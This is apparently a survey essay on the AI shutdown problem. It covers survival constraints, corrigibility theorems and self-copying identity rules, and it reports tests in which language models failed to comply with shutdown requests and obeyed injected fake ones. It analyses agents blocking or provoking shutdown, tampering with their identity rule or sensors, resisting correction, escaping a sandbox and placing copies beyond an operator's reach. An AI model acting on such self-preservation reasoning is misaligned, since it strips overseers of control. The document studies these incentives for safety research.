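A designer might forbid shutdown, or reward the agent for staying on, because a machine has to be running to do its job. This treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this can do in a process with three states. The agent has to pass through a middle state, where its true reward is −1, to reach a large reward, and then waits a long time before it can try again. If the designer also rewards the middle state with one-twentieth of the large reward, and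 the wait is long enough, the agent stays in the middle state forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest possible.

### When shutting down is permitted and costs nothing

An agent that is off can never fail. If the off state isn't in the fatal set, an agent can satisfy any constraint on failure by switching itself off at once, even a constraint that requires it to avoid failure with probability 1. The constraint is therefore always feasible, but the agent may satisfy it trivially.

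The viability kernel also grows. If the corridor robot can safely switch itself off wherever it has battery left, the deletion algorithm removes none of the 12 states in which the robot is away from the charger. A robot three cells from the charger with one unit of battery is now viable, although it will never get back.

In the residual-hazard version, no policy could previously keep the risk of death over an unlimited future below 1 percent. Now the agent can do so by blocking the button, guarding for about 100 steps and then switching itself off. This may suit a machine with a short job. If the risk limit is zero, the agent has to switch off before doing anything.

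In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) define the off states, which an agent can't leave once it enters them, as the safe ones. They call an agent safe if it eventually reaches one of these states. They acknowledge that shutting down immediately makes an agent fairly safe but not very useful, so they also consider agents that do some work first.

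Gunter and colleagues' main result concerns small changes to the environment. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best one shuts down within N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best then shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles being off but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change can create such a state, so a designer who defines safety as being off has to check that the agent is actually off. They also note that an agent can meet their definition while temporarily resisting shutdown, provided it shuts down later.

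### When only human requests are exempt

Under the third label, shutdown is a failure if the agent causes it and an acceptable ending if humans do. A single off state would be the same no matter who pressed the button, so the process needs either two off states or a penalty for the agent pressing it.

Recording who pressed the shutdown button still isn't enough. In the residual version, a zero limit rules out every action except provoking a shutdown, so the agent raises a false alarm, humans press the button, and the shutdown is exempt from the constraint. An agent that can't otherwise meet its constraint has a reason to get humans to end its run.

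Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate the steps that the label "human-initiated shutdown" combines. The agent first makes a decision that can influence whether humans request shutdown. It then decides whether to obey, and after that it shuts down or keeps running. Blocking or provoking a request is part of the first decision, so an exemption for obeying requests doesn't cover it.

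Researchers disagree about whether an agent should ever cause humans to request its shutdown. Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure, for example by reporting a fault, that humans request shutdown whenever letting it continue would do more harm than good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead requires that the agent neither block shutdown nor force it. A false alarm breaks the ban on forcing shutdown, and an honest report might too if the agent makes it in order to be switched off.

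One remedy is to compensate the agent with reward for the future it loses when humans switch it off. In the avoidable version, with no limit on death, an agent that always works and is never interrupted has a value of 50.25. If it receives 50.25 when humans press the button, its value is the same however often they press. Blocking the button would use up a step it could spend working, so the agent doesn't block it.

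The reward for shutdown has to fall within a narrow range. Below about 49.2 the agent blocks the button, and above about 51.3 it provokes the humans into pressing it. Between these values it does neither, but only because each action uses up a step. If neither did, the reward would have to be exact. The reward also has to change whenever the agent's prospects change.

### Why learning code separates two kinds of ending

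Many learning algorithms already make such a payment without describing it that way. After each step they compute a target for the value of the action just taken:

target = r + γ V(s′) if the run continues, and r if it has ended

*Bootstrapping* means using the estimate V(s′) to stand for all later reward. At death there is no later reward, so the target is r alone. But training runs also stop when they reach a time limit, even if the agent is still alive. If the code treats the time limit as death, a worker that survives to the last step gets a target of 1 instead of 50.75, and learns to expect no further reward from that state.

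*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tests the correction, bootstrapping at the time limit, on a grid with two goals. The agent learned to head for the more rewarding goal from anywhere on the grid, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change on simulated walking and running tasks, where runs stop after 1,000 steps by default. The gains were largest on tasks where the agent often reached the limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the distinction as standard practice.

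The code can treat a human's press of the shutdown button as either a true ending or a time limit. If it treats the press as a true ending, the agent learns that it loses all the reward it would have earned later, so it has a reason to block the button. If it treats the press as a time limit, the learning target includes the value of carrying on, which has the same effect as the reward of 50.25.

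Death must remain a true ending, because otherwise the agent would assign a value of 100 to always working, as if it could never die, and ignore the hazard. Treating a button press as a time limit also leaves the agent indifferent to whether the button works, so it has no reason to repair a broken one. The method also depends on the learning rule, because an agent that plans with its own model of the world may correctly predict that a machine earns nothing while it is off.

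### Nayebi's impossibility result

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no single reward function is enough to make an agent *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction. He uses five requirements for corrigibility from Nate Soares and colleagues (2015). The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from asking, must not seek its own shutdown, must ensure that any agents it creates also obey, and must otherwise pursue its task.

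His result covers agents that can't fully observe their environment and that maximise discounted reward. It assumes three features:

1. One action switches the agent off and leads to an absorbing state with a reward of 0.
2. Another action permanently replaces the reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
3. Some catastrophic states have positive rewards by mistake.

In the proof, switching off is worth 0, so the agent won't do it if continuing is worth more. Replacing the reward is worth more than any honest behaviour, so the agent does that whenever it can. In the three-action example, the constant would be worth more than 200, while no honest policy can earn more than 100. Finally, an environment can contain a large reward that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function meets all five requirements in every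 environment of this kind.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, because an agent that can give itself any reward will neglect its task whether or not it has an off switch. The part of the proof about shutdown doesn't involve a human request. It shows that the agent won't switch itself off unprompted, which satisfies the third requirement. Disobedience follows only if we also assume that a request changes neither the agent's rewards nor its expectations.

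Nayebi's solution has five separate rewards, or *heads*, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. If task rewards lie between −B and B, and c is the size of the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect, the weights must satisfy

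α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c) α₅

With B = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, weights of 35, 30, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. Nayebi proves that with such weights, the agent in a single-round game always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone. The first head gives it 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off, so neither blocking nor self-shutdown is worthwhile.

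The weighted sum is still a single number, but it avoids the impossibility result because it rewards deference directly and the game has no action that replaces the reward.

The guarantee is much harder to extend to many rounds, because a disobedient action now could bring rewards later. Nayebi requires the margins between the weights to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in one round, which is 198 times that score at γ = 0.99. He acknowledges that increasing the weights can't achieve these margins once γ reaches one half, and suggests clipping the rewards instead. The condition for the fourth head is stricter. With c = 0.1, γ would have to be below about 0.05, so the agent would barely consider anything beyond the next step.

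A corrigible agent can also do harm. In Nayebi's example, an agent always asks for approval of a harmful action, and a human always grants it. He proves that his design benefits people on balance if the human switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself does no harm.

### Thornley's theorem and a reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without assuming that the agent maximises a reward. Thorstad (2026) restates the theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and disputes what follows from it.

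The agent can prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it, which give increasing probabilities of shutdown. Thornley assumes six things about its preferences:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
4. It doesn't care about shifts of probability between equally good outcomes.
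5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

An agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and one that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably press the button itself. Preventing the press, pressing the button, and leaving it alone lead to the same two outcomes with different probabilities, so the agent chooses the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

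*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes two further theorems by Thornley, under which agents often manipulate the button even when they have to give something up to do so, and notes that patience can strengthen the incentive. Patience also strengthens it in the avoidable version, where a worker loses a step of work by blocking the button. The worker blocks it if γ is above about 0.88 and leaves it alone if γ is lower. A designer could remove the incentive by making the agent short-sighted, but the agent would then lose most of its ability to plan.

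Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the human's request to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. A request can change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that something is wrong, so the agent may expect worse results if it keeps running. An agent that cares about human wishes may also prefer not to ignore a request, and that preference violates the theorem's sixth assumption.

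Suppose the worker concludes from a shutdown request that continuing has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 10,000. Blocking the button is otherwise worth 49.7, so the worker prefers to shut down if p is above about 0.5 percent. Even weak evidence of a catastrophe is enough, but only if the worker's own goals count the catastrophe as a loss.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) explains when this reply works. Human intervention hinders an agent that regards its goal as settled, but can help one that is unsure what it should be doing. The paper conjectures that agents usually treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges rival views. It also cites work by Carey showing that even an uncertain agent may resist intervention if it starts with wrong beliefs about what people want or how rational they are.

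Thorstad's reply responds to arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he asks only whether agents would ignore emphatic warnings of one. His reply offers less reassurance about ordinary shutdowns, such as when an operator asks a working delivery robot to shut down to save money. Such a request gives the robot no reason to expect harm from continuing, so whether it complies depends on how much it cares about the operator's wishes.

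Thornley proposes removing the preference that the theorem depends on. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would not favour a longer run over a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random among the available lengths and to collect as many coins as possible within the chosen length. Thorstad points out that such an agent often chooses the short run even when a longer one offers many more coins, and that the loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more rewarding. A fatal accident also shortens a run, so indifference to length does not by itself give the agent a reason to avoid fatal accidents.

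### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes the fourth label. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do something useful if it fails at that. Martin and colleagues suggested a similar safeguard based on negative rewards. An agent that seeks shutdown would be useless if it could easily reach its off button, so Conitzer puts the button behind a barrier.

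The AI works inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any capability that would worry its designers can escape. The off button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one, which is much stronger. The AI can't reach the button and does its job unless it becomes dangerous, in which case it escapes the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

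Conitzer sketches an informal proof that developers using this method will never build a dangerous AI. It makes four assumptions:

1. Every dangerous level of capability lies above a lower level that is enough to reach the button.
2. Developers test an AI between these two levels before building a stronger one.
3. That AI presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop making stronger systems.

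He calls these assumptions strong and lists ways they could fail. Designers may not foresee every dangerous capability, and companies may respond to each shutdown by making the inner sandbox stronger. The AI could pursue its goal in harmful ways, for instance by creating other systems to make sure it stays off, or by changing the world first so that its plan can't fail. People may also depend on an AI for years before it finds the button.

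Conitzer also worries that the AI would waste its time looking for a way out, but thinks designers can arrange for it to give up after a short while. Whether it would give up depends on how much it values shutdown. Suppose reaching the off state is worth 1,000 to the worker in the avoidable version, humans never press the button, and each escape attempt takes one step. The worker keeps trying as long as it thinks an attempt has more than about a 1 in 1,900 chance of success. If shutdown had strict priority over the task, any chance of success would be enough to keep it trying, and it might never start work.

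### Whether the model itself causes avoidance

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) argue that most possible goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. In many decision-process models, the off state leads only to itself, while other states lead to several futures. If we swap the rewards among states in every possible way, most arrangements put the best future somewhere other than the off state.

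Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), objects that this result depends on how the modeller represents the off state. He replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most arrangements of rewards now favour entering Dreamland.

In a simple case, a very patient agent can settle permanently in the off state or in either of two others, and each state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution. The off state has the highest reward one time in three. If we split it into ten connected states, each with its own random reward, one of those ten has the highest reward of the twelve 83 percent of the time.

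Thorstad expects defenders of the argument to reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. But then we can no longer infer much from the number of states about what an agent will want, including whether it will avoid an ordinary off state.

The objection is convincing against arguments that count possible rewards, but it doesn't affect the four labels, where the designer sets the rewards. The worker in the three-action example blocks the button because being off is worth 0 and working is worth more. Splitting the off state into a thousand states that each give a reward of 0 wouldn't change its choice. An agent can also avoid endings without any absorbing state. Conitzer cites a study in which agents driven by curiosity learned not to die in computer games. Death only sent them back to the start, but they avoided it because the start had become too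 familiar.

### How current models respond to shutdown requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven current language models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded software tasks. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, the models did not comply 0.8 to 3.6 percent of the time on average, depending on the type of task. The highest rate for a single model on one type of task was 11.7 percent, and several models complied almost every time.

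The signature check matters because an agent that exempts only human requests has to recognise them. Without it, every model complied less often on at least one of two benchmarks, and one model failed to stop 47.5 percent of the time. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised requests in the data the models read. One model obeyed 26 of 32 and another obeyed none. In general, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with false ones.

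The models sometimes failed to comply even after the check had confirmed the request. In the tests based on real developers' sessions, these cases made up 61 percent of the non-compliant responses. The reasons the models gave included doubts about the request and a wish to finish the task.

An earlier study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found much higher rates. According to Thorstad, the three most capable of its thirteen models failed to comply in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent or less for two of them, but only to 72 percent for the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Thorstad adds that the earlier study used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm.

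None of these results shows that a model values its own survival. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) makes this point about a small model that sometimes chose to keep a process running. A model may carry on only because it was trained to finish tasks, just as the worker blocks the button only to keep earning reward.

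## Copies, successors and the definition of the surviving agent

When an operator switches off an agent, its program usually stays on disk, and the same program may be running on other machines. Whether the agent has reached its fatal state depends on an *identity rule*, a stated test for which future systems count as the same agent. The agent has ended when nothing that remains passes the test. Two designers can therefore write the same constraint, with the same 1 percent limit, and forbid different things because their identity rules differ.

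### Why a wider rule lowers the measured risk

Let R be an identity rule, and let F(R) be the set of world states in which nothing passes it. Suppose another rule W is wider, meaning that it accepts everything R accepts and perhaps more. If nothing in a state passes W, then nothing in that state passes R either, so

F(W) ⊆ F(R)

Every run that enters F(W) therefore also enters F(R). The probability of each run depends on the policy and the environment, not on the rule, so for any fixed policy

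P(the run enters F(W)) ≤ P(the run enters F(R))

The proof also covers rules that depend on the past, such as one that accepts only descendants of the original program, as long as the state records that history.

The inequality compares two ways of scoring the same policy, but a wider rule can still put the agent in more danger because the agent may choose a different policy under it. Suppose the agent in the residual-hazard version of the three-action example has one backup on another machine. The backup has a hazard of 0.001 per step, and nobody replaces it. The designer limits the risk of the agent's end within 100 steps to 10 percent. If only the running machine counts, the agent can't work at every step, because its risk would be 63 percent. If the backup counts too, the risk of working at every step is 0.63 × 0.095, or about 6 percent, so the agent may do it. The wider rule therefore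 lets the probability of losing both machines rise to 6 percent, when under the narrow rule it was at most 0.1 × 0.095, or about 1 percent.

### Rules that are too strict or too loose

*The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) lists eight ways for an agent to decide which future observations are its own. It could count only those made in the same body, those of its first copy, those of all its copies, or those of every agent that shares an ancestor with it. It could also count those of any agent with the same memory contents, whether or not that agent is a copy of the original.

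The strictest rule, which Ring and Orseau's survival agent follows, counts any change to the agent's code as death. If "code" includes everything the agent has learned, its first update counts as death, so every policy that involves learning violates the constraint with probability one. An agent that doesn't learn can satisfy the constraint only if nobody ever repairs or upgrades its software.

A designer can soften the rule by counting the program as part of the agent but not its memory. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes roughly this distinction. In its framework, a Q-learning agent does not modify its policy as it learns, because the policy is a fixed function from the agent's whole history to its next action. The agent's choice in a particular state still changes with experience.

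The survival agent may still learn very little. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. They argue that once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it will never try that action again. If the action later becomes harmless, the agent won't find out. The deletion is only a temporary interruption if restored code counts as survival, but it is fatal under a constraint against ever losing the code.

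At the other extreme, the definition counts any stored copy or like-minded successor as the agent, so a single backup is enough to satisfy the constraint. If thousands of people have downloaded the agent's program, hardly anything it does could destroy every copy, so the constraint has almost no effect on its choices. The agent could trivially satisfy the constraint while wrecking every robot it controls, even though the designer presumably wanted to protect the robots.

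A graded rule avoids choosing between these extremes, at least at first. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, proposes that a mind in state a should value the experiences of a mind in state b with a weight of roughly

w(b | a) ∝ 2^(−K(b | a))

where K(b | a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces b from a. Each extra 10 bits of difference reduces the weight about a thousandfold. The proposal is speculative, and nobody can compute K in general. The weight also never reaches exactly zero, so a constraint against its reaching zero would forbid nothing. The designer would have to choose a minimum weight, which turns the graded measure back into a yes-or-no rule.

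Another option is to do without an identity rule. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, discuss a framework by Orseau and Ring in which an agent treats its future versions as part of the environment. The agent has to convince itself that they will behave well, whether it leaves its code alone or redesigns itself completely. Such an agent cares about what its successors do and has no separate reason to care whether they are the same agent.

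### When the agent can change the rule or the sensor

An agent that can edit its own software may be able to edit its identity rule. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they evaluate such a change:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal but does not predict that a change will alter its behaviour.
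- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goal and does predict the change in its behaviour.

The theorems concern utility functions, but similar reasoning applies to a survival constraint. Suppose the agent in the avoidable-hazard version, with a limit of zero, can rewrite its identity rule at any time without using up a step. The hedonistic agent changes the rule so that everything counts as the agent. No outcome is then a failure, so it works until it dies, with a value of 50.25 instead of 20. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping the rule and changing it, so it may change it by accident. The realistic agent predicts that under the new rule it would work, which leads to death as the present rule defines it, so it keeps the present rule and guards.

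*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al.) proves that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by its original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion, but assumed that the agent modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better. Everitt et al. drop that assumption, so their result holds even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between equally good options. They do assume that the agent knows in advance how each change would affect it.

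The realistic agent also resists correction. If its designers discover that the rule wrongly treats a routine upgrade as death, the agent has a reason to stop them from fixing it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this problem arises whenever the designers get the initial goal wrong.

The agent can also leave the rule alone and tamper with the sensor the rule relies on. Suppose a monitor sends an "alive" signal at every step and the constraint requires that the signal never stop. An agent that can make the signal permanent satisfies the constraint whatever happens to the machine. Ring and Orseau's survival agent has less reason to do this, because its utility depends on the code itself, which its delusion box cannot falsify. It also needs accurate information about threats, so Ring and Orseau expect it not to use the box in most environments. The theorem about realistic agents does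 not rule out sensor tampering, because it covers changes to the agent's goal, not to its inputs.

### How copies can make survival possible

With a suitable identity rule, an agent can survive indefinitely even if every machine it runs on will eventually fail. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, count an individual as alive while at least one copy exists. Each copy fails with probability μ in each step. If there are N copies, they fail independently and the survivors promptly replace any that are lost, then all of them fail in the same step with probability μᴺ. With N(t) copies at step t, the probability of surviving forever is

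P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

A fixed number of copies lowers the hazard but keeps it constant over time. With μ = 0.01, three copies reduce it to one in a million, but the individual still dies eventually. For P to be positive, the hazards must have a finite sum, so the number of copies has to keep growing.

If N(t) = t, then

P = 0.99 × 0.9999 × 0.999999 × … ≈ 0.99

Nearly all the risk comes from the first step, when there is only one copy.

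Much slower growth can be enough. If N(t) = logₐ t, the hazard at step t is

μ^(logₐ t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ) / ln a

These hazards have a finite sum if b is above 1, which means a must be below 1/μ, or below 100 at μ = 0.01. The table shows what happens at this μ when the individual keeps whole copies.

| Number of copies at step t | Copies at step 1,000,000 | Probability of surviving forever |
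|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 0 |
| t | 1,000,000 | 0.990 |
| 1, plus 1 for every tenfold increase in t | 7 | 0.904 |
| 1, plus 1 for every thousandfold increase in t | 3 | 0 |

Sandberg and Armstrong also calculate how fast the individual must copy itself, but their formula appears to contain an error. It divides by μ, the share of copies that fail, when it should divide by the surviving share, 1 − μ. At μ = 0.01, their formula would eventually require every survivor to make 99 new copies per step, while the corrected version requires one new copy for every 99 survivors.

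### When copies fail together

The formula μᴺ assumes independent failures. Copies in the same building can burn in the same fire, and copies of the same program can share a bug. Sandberg and Armstrong give a simple case in which a fraction r of M copies share one fate and the rest are independent. All of them then fail together with probability

μ^(1 + (1 − r)M)

If half the copies always survive or fail together, 100 copies are only as good as 51 independent ones. The individual then needs about twice as many copies, but it is still enough for their number to grow logarithmically.

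A *common-mode* risk, which destroys every copy at once, is much worse. If it has probability c per step, the total hazard is

c + (1 − c) μᴺ

and no number of copies can reduce this below c. With c at one in a million and μ = 0.01, three copies last about 500,000 steps on average, and no number of further copies can extend this beyond a million. If c never shrinks, death is certain.

Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks to dominate in practice. Some come from the copying system itself, which may fail to detect a lost copy or may replace it with a faulty one. They suggest running several independent copying systems and increasing their number logarithmically too. Other risks are external, and no arrangement of copies removes them. The ultimate one is that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information.

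### When the danger declines

Sandberg and Armstrong also consider a risk that falls over time as

μ(t) = k t^(−α)

For α between 0 and 1, they conclude that the number of copies must still grow in proportion to (1 − α) log t. But if the survivors replace lost copies at every step, N copies all fail in the same step with probability

kᴺ t^(−αN)

The sum of these hazards is finite whenever αN is above 1. A fixed number of copies is therefore enough, provided it exceeds 1/α.

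With k = 0.1, α = 0.5 and three copies, the hazard is 0.001/t^1.5, and the individual survives forever with probability 0.997. With two copies, the hazard is 0.01/t, and death is certain.

The two answers differ because Sandberg and Armstrong rescale time so that the risk per unit is constant. As the danger falls, each unit covers more real steps. Here the first unit covers about 35 steps, but a unit starting at step 1,000,000 covers about 10,000. Their result applies if the individual repairs its losses only once per unit, so that repairs become rarer as the world becomes safer. They also say that one extra copy is enough when α = 1, which is consistent with the rule that N must exceed 1/α.

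### A constraint that demands more machines

Without a time limit, no policy in the residual-hazard version can keep the risk of death below 1 percent, but copying makes this possible. Suppose the agent survives as long as any copy is running, and that it starts with two copies and adds one each time its age grows tenfold. The risk of ever losing all the copies is then about 0.1 percent, even if every copy works at every step.

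The constraint now allows the agent to work but requires it to keep acquiring machines. It needs 8 by step 1,000,000 and 11 by step 1,000,000,000, and it has to replace about 1 in 100 at every step. The total grows slowly but has no upper limit. The machines must also fail independently, which in practice means separate sites, power supplies and perhaps owners. An operator who can delete every copy at once is a common-mode risk, so the agent has a reason to put some copies beyond the operator's reach.

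If the permitted risk is exactly zero, copying does not make the constraint feasible, because the probability of losing all N copies, μᴺ, is positive for every finite N. A multiplier would rise forever, and the agent would keep adding copies in response. Suppose the group receives a total reward of 1 per step, each copy uses 0.2 of reward per step to run, and each has a hazard of 0.01. With a penalty of a million for losing them all, the agent keeps four copies, and each hundredfold increase in the penalty adds one more. At 100 million it keeps five, whose upkeep uses the whole reward, and at 10 billion it keeps six, whose upkeep exceeds the reward.

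An agent may copy itself for reasons other than survival. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that make identical copies of themselves to do a single task better or more efficiently. A designer who sees an agent copying itself therefore can't assume that the survival constraint is the cause.

### Orseau's copied and teleported agents

In Sandberg and Armstrong's model, an individual loses nothing when one of its copies dies, as long as another survives. Orseau models how an agent would behave under this and other views. In these models, the world consists of *slots*, roughly robot bodies, each of which holds at most one agent. The environment can copy an agent into another slot or delete it, and the agents do not interact.

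In one experiment, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′ or move to another slot for a reward of R. A *copy-centred* agent, which values all its direct copies equally, moves whenever R is larger than R′. A *slot-centred* agent, which values only what happens in its own slot, never moves.

In the other experiment, the environment first copies the agent into the new slot, where the copy receives R. The original remains in the old slot for one more step, receives nothing, and is then deleted. The result is the same as before, with one program in the new slot, but the copy-centred agent now moves only if

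R > R′ × (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)

If each copy has a weight of one half, the value V of teleporting at every step satisfies V = (R + γV)/2, where R is the reward for teleporting, so V = R/(2 − γ). Staying forever is worth R′/(1 − γ), where R′ is the reward for staying. At γ = 0.99, R must be 101 times R′ for teleporting to be worth as much as staying.

The copy-centred agent therefore treats each teleportation as a 50% chance of death, while the slot-centred agent treats it as certain death. Under the rule that the agent survives if any copy does, teleportation carries no risk.

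AIXI, the theoretical agent that learns about its environment, teleports in both experiments whenever R is larger than R′. It never expects to be the copy that is deleted, because only the surviving copy continues to learn, and its memories contain no deletions. Orseau suggests this expectation may be an anthropic bias. It resembles the way Martin and colleagues' agents underestimate their own hazard.

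Orseau also tested a slot-centred version of AIXI that does not know which slot it is in. This agent keeps following a policy if the experimenter has forced it to do so for long enough. It refuses copying if it has never been copied, but accepts it if it always has been. Orseau calls this identity defined by habituation, and compares the agent with a person forced to undergo duplication every night. One duplicate wakes in a blue room, and the other is painlessly killed in a red room. After a thousand nights, the survivor remembers waking in the blue room every time, as any survivor would however many duplicates had died, and may feel safe enough to accept another night for $100,000.

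The companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), attributes these differences to each agent's beliefs about its future, which depend on how the designer defines its value function. A designer can therefore make the same agent seek teleportation or refuse it by changing only the identity rule.

### Counting AIs for legal purposes

Courts need to identify AI agents for a different reason, to determine which one caused a harm. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 legal proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes a hypothetical home assistant that offers to improve an internet connection. It creates 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as 18.

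Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with stable goals. The law needs thick identity to influence AIs directly, because penalising the wrong agent deters nobody. Physical hardware doesn't show where one AI ends and another begins, since even a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips. This is also a problem for any slot-centred survival rule.

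Arbel and colleagues' solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and the AI managing the company could give other AIs limited permission to act for it. This would provide thin identity by connecting every action to the owners. The researchers expect thick identity to follow because AIs need resources to pursue their goals, so those in control would share power only with AIs that had the same goals. Over time, each company would come to behave like one coherent agent. This prediction rests on incentives, and AIs that found ways to cooperate across companies could undermine it.

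If a designer used the A-corp as an identity rule, the agent would survive the replacement of every program in the company, but a perfect copy outside the company would not count as the same agent. If bankruptcy ended the company, a survival constraint would require the agent to hold on to money. The agent would then have a reason to avoid fines, as intended under the proposal, but also to accumulate more wealth than its task requires.

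### Whether a stored model has ended

Developers of language models already face a practical version of the question. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* recounts that Anthropic announced commitments on retiring its models on November 4, 2025. Anthropic promised to preserve the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for at least the lifetime of the company. The promise covers every model it has released publicly and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. Anthropic also promised to interview models about their retirement and keep a report.

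A model can go out of use even if its weights are kept. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to a model fail after its retirement date. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, with a retirement date of January 5, 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company kept Opus 3 available as an exception but made no similar promise for later models.

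Other developers' retirement schedules also concern access. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists December 11, 2026 as the date OpenAI removes its original GPT-5 family from its API. From December 1, Google redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model. A rule that checks only whether requests to a model's name still get an answer would count Gemini 2.5 Pro as surviving, even though a different model answers them.

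Whether a retired model has ended when its last process stops depends on whether survival requires a running process or only stored weights. Both definitions leave out the model's context, the text it is working with, which may also be part of the agent. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* separates having the same weights from having a similar context. An agent that has spent weeks on a task may have most of what it has learned in its context, and the company can preserve the weights without preserving the context.

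In a decision process, storage is not an absorbing state if someone may restart the model, even though the model can do nothing to bring this about. Whether storage is an end in practice depends on how likely a restart is. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that the company restarts a stored model and a 5 percent chance that the company closes and the weights are lost. The model then has a 1 in 6 chance of ever running again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, criticises the pledge for tying the models' fate to that of one company, since they could all be lost at once if it closes. He suggests a commitment to have others take over the weights in that case.

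The Decoder reports that safety was a major reason for the commitments, because some Claude models had tried to avoid shutdown in tests. The promise to store a model's weights can give it less reason to resist retirement only if the model, like the company, regards those weights as itself. *The Artificial Self* reports that models tend towards different ideas of what they are, and that expectations about identity can influence a model even through seemingly unrelated conversation.

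Starlight (2026) claims in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that newer ones are much less so. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. The essay is unfinished and comes from a group that opposes how developers retire models. Newer models may also count stored weights as survival, or their training may only have changed how they talk about retirement. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether a model's resistance to shutdown changes when they tell it that its weights will be deleted rather than stored.
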